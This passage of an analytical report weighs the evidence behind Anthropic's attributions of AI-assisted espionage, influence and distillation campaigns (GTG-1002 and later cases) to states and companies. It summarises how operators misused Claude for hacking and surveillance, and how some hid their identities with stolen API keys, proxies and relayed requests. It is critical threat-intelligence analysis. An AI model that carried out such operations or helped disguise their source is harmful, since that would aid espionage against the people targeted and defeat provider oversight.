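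Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the people behind such studies of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour them over makers of open-source models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* presented this as a challenge to the attribution, although LeCun does not mention China in the remarks it quoted. He did repost a comment by Arnaud Bertrand, who had asked Claude to look for evidence for the attribution in Anthropic's report. Claude could check only the published text, which gives no basis for naming China.

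Anthropic did have an interest in attributing the hacking to China in particular. Graham told Congress that export controls on advanced chips had forced Chinese operators to rely on American models, where Anthropic could catch them, and he argued for keeping the controls. His argument would have been much weaker if the hackers had been criminals from somewhere else. This is a good reason to ask Anthropic for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the attribution is false. Most security companies that attribute attacks to states have a similar interest, because they also sell protection against those attacks.

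### How much of the attack Claude carried out

Much of the scepticism in November 2025 was about Anthropic's estimate that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, rather than about the link to China. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quoted researchers who doubted the estimate. Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, could not believe that attackers got more obedience from AI models than ordinary users ever do. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often humans had stepped in.

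These doubts could all be correct and the operators could still have worked for the Chinese state. In one respect, the doubts support that attribution. Anthropic preliminarily estimated that Claude let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. If so, a very small group could have run the campaign without a government's money. But if the critics are right that people did much more of the work, the campaign needed a larger staff, which makes a state a somewhat more likely employer.

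### The responses in Beijing and Washington

China's government rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian told a Bloomberg reporter that he was "not familiar with the specifics", dismissed "groundless accusations", and said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). The Star's headline called the claim "refuted", but Lin offered no evidence against it. A government would probably deny such an accusation whether or not it was responsible, so the denial is very weak evidence. His complaint about a lack of evidence was more reasonable, because Anthropic had published almost none by then.

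Members of Congress mostly accepted the attribution. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited Anthropic's disclosures and public reporting when it asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. In its press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, the committee kept the words "high confidence" and credited the assessment to Anthropic.

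Some members left out both qualifications at the December hearing. Representative Seth Magaziner said that the Chinese government had "just launched" the first known AI-powered cyber attack "against our country". Anthropic had blamed a state-sponsored group, not the government itself, and had not publicly identified any American target. Graham's written statement referred to "foreign governments and global companies", and Hassan and Ernst had asked two weeks before the hearing whether the group had targeted US agencies or contractors.

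The hearing produced no independent corroboration. Royal Hansen, a Google security executive who testified beside Graham, referred to "the attack described by Anthropic" and offered no findings of his own about who was behind it. When a member asked what visibility CISA and its parent department had into such incidents, Graham said he was not familiar with the details. The senators had also asked the National Cyber Director to tell them by 9 January 2026 which US agencies were involved in the investigation. An agency that had examined the infrastructure itself could have provided the independent check that the public case lacked.

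## The September 2026 report: graded claims and the limits of provider records

In November 2025, Anthropic gave a single confidence level for all its claims about GTG-1002. Its September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic gave no confidence level for most of these cases, but in a few it graded individual claims separately.

### What each level applies to

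| Label | Wording | The claim it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-14010 | Low confidence | The actor was a contractor for Chinese state security, "rather than a state security organ acting directly" |
| GTG-14022 | Medium confidence | The actor was a contractor with government clients, not a state body |
| GTG-14022 | High confidence | Two linked clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor |
| GTG-34007 | High confidence | Two units were "associated with" Iranian paramilitary domestic security entities |
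| GTG-84002 | High confidence | The operation had links to United Arab Emirates (UAE) government officials |
| GTG-24015 | High confidence | The actors gave Claude's output to Russian state media, and state-aligned outlets published it |
| Seven distillation labels | High confidence | Specific AI labs based in China ran the campaigns |
| GTG-20006 | "Consistent with public reporting", no level | The actor's link to Midnight Blizzard |
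| GTG-17001 | "We assess", no level | The actor had ties to a Chinese defence manufacturer, but Anthropic cannot name a specific entity |

GTG-14010 tried to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria, and Anthropic calls the operation "PRC government-aligned" without qualification. Its low confidence applies only to whether the actor worked for a state security agency as a contractor or inside one. The actor drafted tenders and brochures for government clients, as a vendor would. But the actor also singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang, and Anthropic argues that only someone coordinating with security services inside China could use those relatives as leverage. A trusted contractor might be able to do that too, so low confidence seems about right.

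Anthropic does not define its levels, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence it requires for each one. Only 12 of the 39 labels have an explicit level, and seven of those share one sentence that introduces the distillation cases. Elsewhere Anthropic writes "we assess" or "we believe", or states the link without qualification. A missing level doesn't necessarily mean the evidence is weak. Anthropic gave none when it traced GTG-54002's roughly 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, although it had found that the sites shared one hosting deployment.

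Some headings also go further than the graded claims. Anthropic calls the GTG-84002 operation "UAE-directed" in its heading, but has high confidence only in a link to UAE officials, who might have ordered the work or merely received it. Anthropic also describes GTG-04001 as both "state-aligned" and "state-directed", though an actor can share a government's aims without taking its instructions.

### Four judgements about GTG-14022

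GTG-14022 used Claude to write briefings for Chinese officials on dissidents, ethnic minorities and foreign news coverage. Anthropic makes at least four judgements about who was responsible:

- The operation was based in China (no level).
- Two clusters of accounts belonged to one actor (high confidence).
- That actor was a contractor with government clients (medium confidence).
- The clients were "likely connected" to state security or to the party bodies that manage ideology and influence (a word of likelihood, with no confidence level).

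The judgement about the accounts is the easiest to support from Anthropic's own records, because the clusters shared infrastructure. It could be right even if Anthropic is wrong about everything else. The judgement about the clients depends on the one about the contractor, because a government office would have had no clients.

The actor told Claude to play an analyst serving the Chinese government, and some briefings recommended measures that only a state could carry out. This is good evidence that officials were the intended readers. It doesn't help much in determining whether the actor was a contractor or a civil servant, since both would write for officials. Anthropic also takes the volume of work, 15 to more than 30 articles a day, as a sign of bureaucracy. But the actor had automated the process, so one person could have managed it.

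Anthropic published little evidence that specifically points to a contractor, and its medium confidence in that claim probably rests on evidence it kept private. Citing GTG-14022 as a "high-confidence" attribution to the Chinese government is a mistake, because Anthropic gave that confidence level to a different claim.

### What people tell Claude

Security companies often have to work backwards from an intrusion or a published post, but a model provider can watch operators while they are still planning. Some operators also openly identify themselves. The people behind GTG-34001 used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide that they were in Iran, but repeatedly told Claude where they were, which propaganda institutions they worked for and what their jobs were. Anthropic also found the institutions' branding in document footers, and public sources corroborated the roles of some of the people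 involved.

The evidence for GTG-34007 is also strong. One of its two units gave Claude the source code of "Arman", a surveillance system that stored people's national ID numbers, beliefs and criminal records. An outsider would have had trouble obtaining that code. Anthropic also found signs that the actors responded to requests from senior Iranian officials, which comes closer to showing state direction than a list of targets would.

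For GTG-24015, Anthropic compared Claude's output with what Russian state media published. A post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched Claude's text exactly, and at least some material reached a live broadcast. An exact match is much better evidence of a connection than similar opinions would be, provided Claude produced the text first, which Anthropic should be able to check in its records. The match doesn't establish who commissioned the work, and Anthropic says it can't determine how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

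The published evidence on GTG-84002 is weaker than "high confidence" might suggest. A file of standing instructions named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work, but a consultant hoping to win a contract could have written the same thing. Anthropic also found that the actor paid for the social media network, but did not say where the money came from. Anthropic may well have better evidence that it chose not to publish.

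### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic began investigating GTG-04001 after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The project had reported that Wagner created and funded Radio Lengo Songo, the Central African station at the centre of the operation. According to Anthropic, outside reporting independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. Anthropic then linked the actor to Politology, a Wagner influence branch believed to have come under the control of Russia's SVR in 2023. The confirmed identities strengthen the case, but they don't by themselves prove that the SVR gave this actor orders.

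GTG-20006 has more detailed outside support. On 31 July Microsoft (2026) described CaptiveCrunch, a campaign that used hotel Wi-Fi networks to reach travellers' devices, and Anthropic writes that GTG-20006 used the same method. Microsoft attributes the campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard, the SVR-linked group. Microsoft cites similarities to earlier Midnight Blizzard operations in phishing, email theft and choice of victims, but also acknowledges some resemblance to an operation by Forest Blizzard, a different Russian group.

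The two accounts appear to match on at least one small detail. Anthropic lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service". But Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so the companies did not work independently, and the "public reporting" that Anthropic calls consistent with its attribution may rest partly on Anthropic's own data.

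Anthropic never states that GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 are the same group. It describes the actor's tradecraft and targeting as consistent with Russian "state-nexus" espionage in general. Jayaprakash, reporting for Reuters, wrote more specifically that the tradecraft was consistent with Midnight Blizzard.

Anthropic attributes GTG-54009 to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, or someone acting for it. It notes that the actor's platform closely resembled a product in a leaked S2T brochure that journalists had described in 2023. The resemblance is suggestive, but other surveillance companies may sell similar products. The attribution therefore needs some further link between S2T and the account, and Anthropic does not describe one.

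### When the account holder is someone else

GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use Claude at the key owner's expense. The hacktivist rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with that of the real owners. An investigator who looked only at account details would blame the keys' owners. Anthropic lists "cover" among the benefits that criminals get from stolen credentials.

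Resellers create a different problem because they put many customers behind one account. In one of the unlabelled biology cases, an account that drafted a grant application for virus research turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An analyst who assumed the account had only one user would have wrongly attributed all of those messages to a single virologist.

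Sometimes the person typing doesn't know that their request is going to Claude. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests that exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Without evidence of the forwarding, an investigator could easily have concluded that a Chinese military unit and a Russian defence agency were using Claude.

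### False claims and missing context

People also lie to Claude or exaggerate. GTG-27005, the freelance team developing an autonomous drone swarm in Russia, claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence and two state-backed technology programmes. Anthropic could not verify this. If the claim is true, the team could be both freelance and state-funded.

GTG-17001 posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic concluded that the actor was working on a proposal for the Chinese navy. It was reasonable to doubt GTG-17001's story but believe GTG-34001's operators, who told Claude they worked for an Iranian propaganda office. Someone who wants help with a weapon has an obvious reason to pretend to be American. GTG-34001's operators had much less to gain from lying about their employer, and Anthropic had other evidence in their case.

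As with GTG-1002, much of an operation may take place where Anthropic cannot see it. The company writes that it loses sight of influence operations once they go live. GTG-14010 collected messages on separate infrastructure before bringing them to Claude, and Anthropic only suspects that the results went to a case officer. GTG-50027's surveillance platform for Mali ran on local models, not on Claude.

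Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, but it sometimes still treats sophistication as evidence. It credits GTG-17003, an actor who researched directed-energy weapons, with "state-grade tradecraft" because the research was broad and sophisticated. Its examples include ranking sources by credibility, using the analytic frameworks of Western intelligence agencies and producing long appendices, all of which a capable model can do on request. The briefings' restricted audience of Chinese leaders is better evidence of a state connection, though Anthropic learned of that audience from the actor's own use of Claude.

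### Known operators, unknown sponsors

Anthropic came unusually close to identifying the people behind GTG-10007, publishing far more personal detail than it did about GTG-1002. It places the group's Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha and describes two of them as undergraduates in computing and communications. One had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at QiAnXin, another security company.

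Yet Anthropic does not say that the Chinese state directed the students. It calls the operation espionage and notes that the group's automated collection matched state intelligence priorities. But the group concentrated its hands-on hacking on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. The students might have been working for a government client or building a portfolio for job interviews. Even if Anthropic knows their names, it might have no evidence of a sponsor.

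CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the operation to "two Chinese undergraduates". That is narrower than Anthropic's claim that two of the operators were undergraduates. Anthropic does not give the size of the whole group.

It is unclear whether GTG-50014 is one group. Anthropic uses the label for "multiple clusters" of criminals it suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates. It says the clusters had their own tools and ways of working, but concludes from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to "the same overall operation". Stealing data and demanding money is too common an objective to establish that. Shared servers, payments or stolen keys would be better evidence, but Anthropic does not clearly link all the clusters through any of these. For now, it is safest to treat GTG-50014 as a set of related cases, and not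 to automatically attribute a crime by one affiliate, such as the French-speaking operator "frkoo", to the others.

### The accusations against Chinese AI companies

The distillation attributions differ from the rest because they name large companies that compete with Anthropic.

| Label | Company | Anthropic's allegation | Exchanges observed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-16005 | Alibaba | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models | Over 151 million, May to July |
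| GTG-16002 | Moonshot | Answered some Kimi users with Claude and saved exchanges for training | Over 23 million, May to July |
| GTG-16001 | DeepSeek | Sent selected users' requests to Claude and saved exchanges for training | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| GTG-16006 | Zhipu | Collected and cleaned Claude's reasoning to train its GLM models | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| GTG-16008 | Xiaomi | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to make training data | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
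| GTG-16012 | SenseTime | Bought users' exchanges with Claude from data vendors | No figure |
| GTG-16003 | MiniMax | Ran a reseller through a shell company to collect exchanges | No figure |

Anthropic has high confidence about which labs ran these campaigns but is more careful about some of their motives. It writes that the evidence "suggests" MiniMax created its reseller to harvest data, and that Xiaomi "may have" offered a free trial for a similar purpose.

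The report explains less about how Anthropic traced the traffic to each company. Most of the labs reached Claude through proxy services, and some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided that traffic, or how it ruled out the possibility that an intermediary selling access to Kimi had swapped in Claude without Moonshot's knowledge. GTG-50021 made the reverse swap, selling "Claude" access that actually led to another model.

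The Alibaba figures also need more explanation. In June Anthropic told US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The September figure for May to July is about five times as large. The traffic may have grown, or Anthropic may have later traced more of it to Alibaba.

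Anthropic has a commercial stake in these claims. Fortune (2026) described potential damage to the company's competitive edge and said export controls could do little to undo it. In *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, 林 (2026) reports that Jacob Klein told Bloomberg unauthorised distillation lets competitors shorten their research and charge lower prices. Klein also acknowledged that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models. The dispute is therefore more about permission, fake accounts and customers' data than about distillation itself.

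Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours, 林 reports. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang's (2026) article on the June accusation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The expert they quoted, Tian Feng, called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's technology. He used to lead a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

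China's Commerce Ministry called US distillation claims groundless on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry was responding to the US government a day before Anthropic published its report, so it did not address the report's new details. It described distillation as common practice and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, the ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and also defended distillation as widespread, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The defence that distillation is common doesn't answer the allegation that companies used fraudulent accounts or passed on their customers' data.

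The Kimi K3 dispute began in July, when the White House claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. Anthropic does not repeat the claim in its September report. It describes Moonshot sending most of the relayed requests to Opus models, and the only lab it describes targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up.

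In the week of Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" distillation, CyberScoop reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds that their advisory named six firms. The accusation gives Anthropic's claims some support, but Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on its data. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own server logs would be a better test of whether they forwarded requests to Claude.

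### What outsiders can now check

Anthropic published indicators for many of the September cases, after critics complained that it had released none for GTG-1002. For the dating-app network GTG-15001, it listed web domains, a network address and the names of app packages, which other companies can search for in their own records. Microsoft published domains, addresses and file fingerprints for CaptiveCrunch, so researchers can also check whether these overlap with the indicators for GTG-20006.

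Some of the other "indicators" are less useful for checking an attribution. Anthropic's list for GTG-14021 includes actor profiles and "institutional attribution", which are conclusions rather than technical traces. For GTG-14020 it lists the actor's vocabulary and document templates. These might help another AI company recognise similar prompts, but a bank or ministry couldn't search its network traffic for them. Anthropic does not appear to have published indicator lists for the weapons or distillation cases.

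Martin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded the report. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies would stop sharing such findings without incentives or a legal requirement. Martin also noted that Anthropic gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so the cases can't show how often its investigations fail to identify anyone or how often it later changes its mind.
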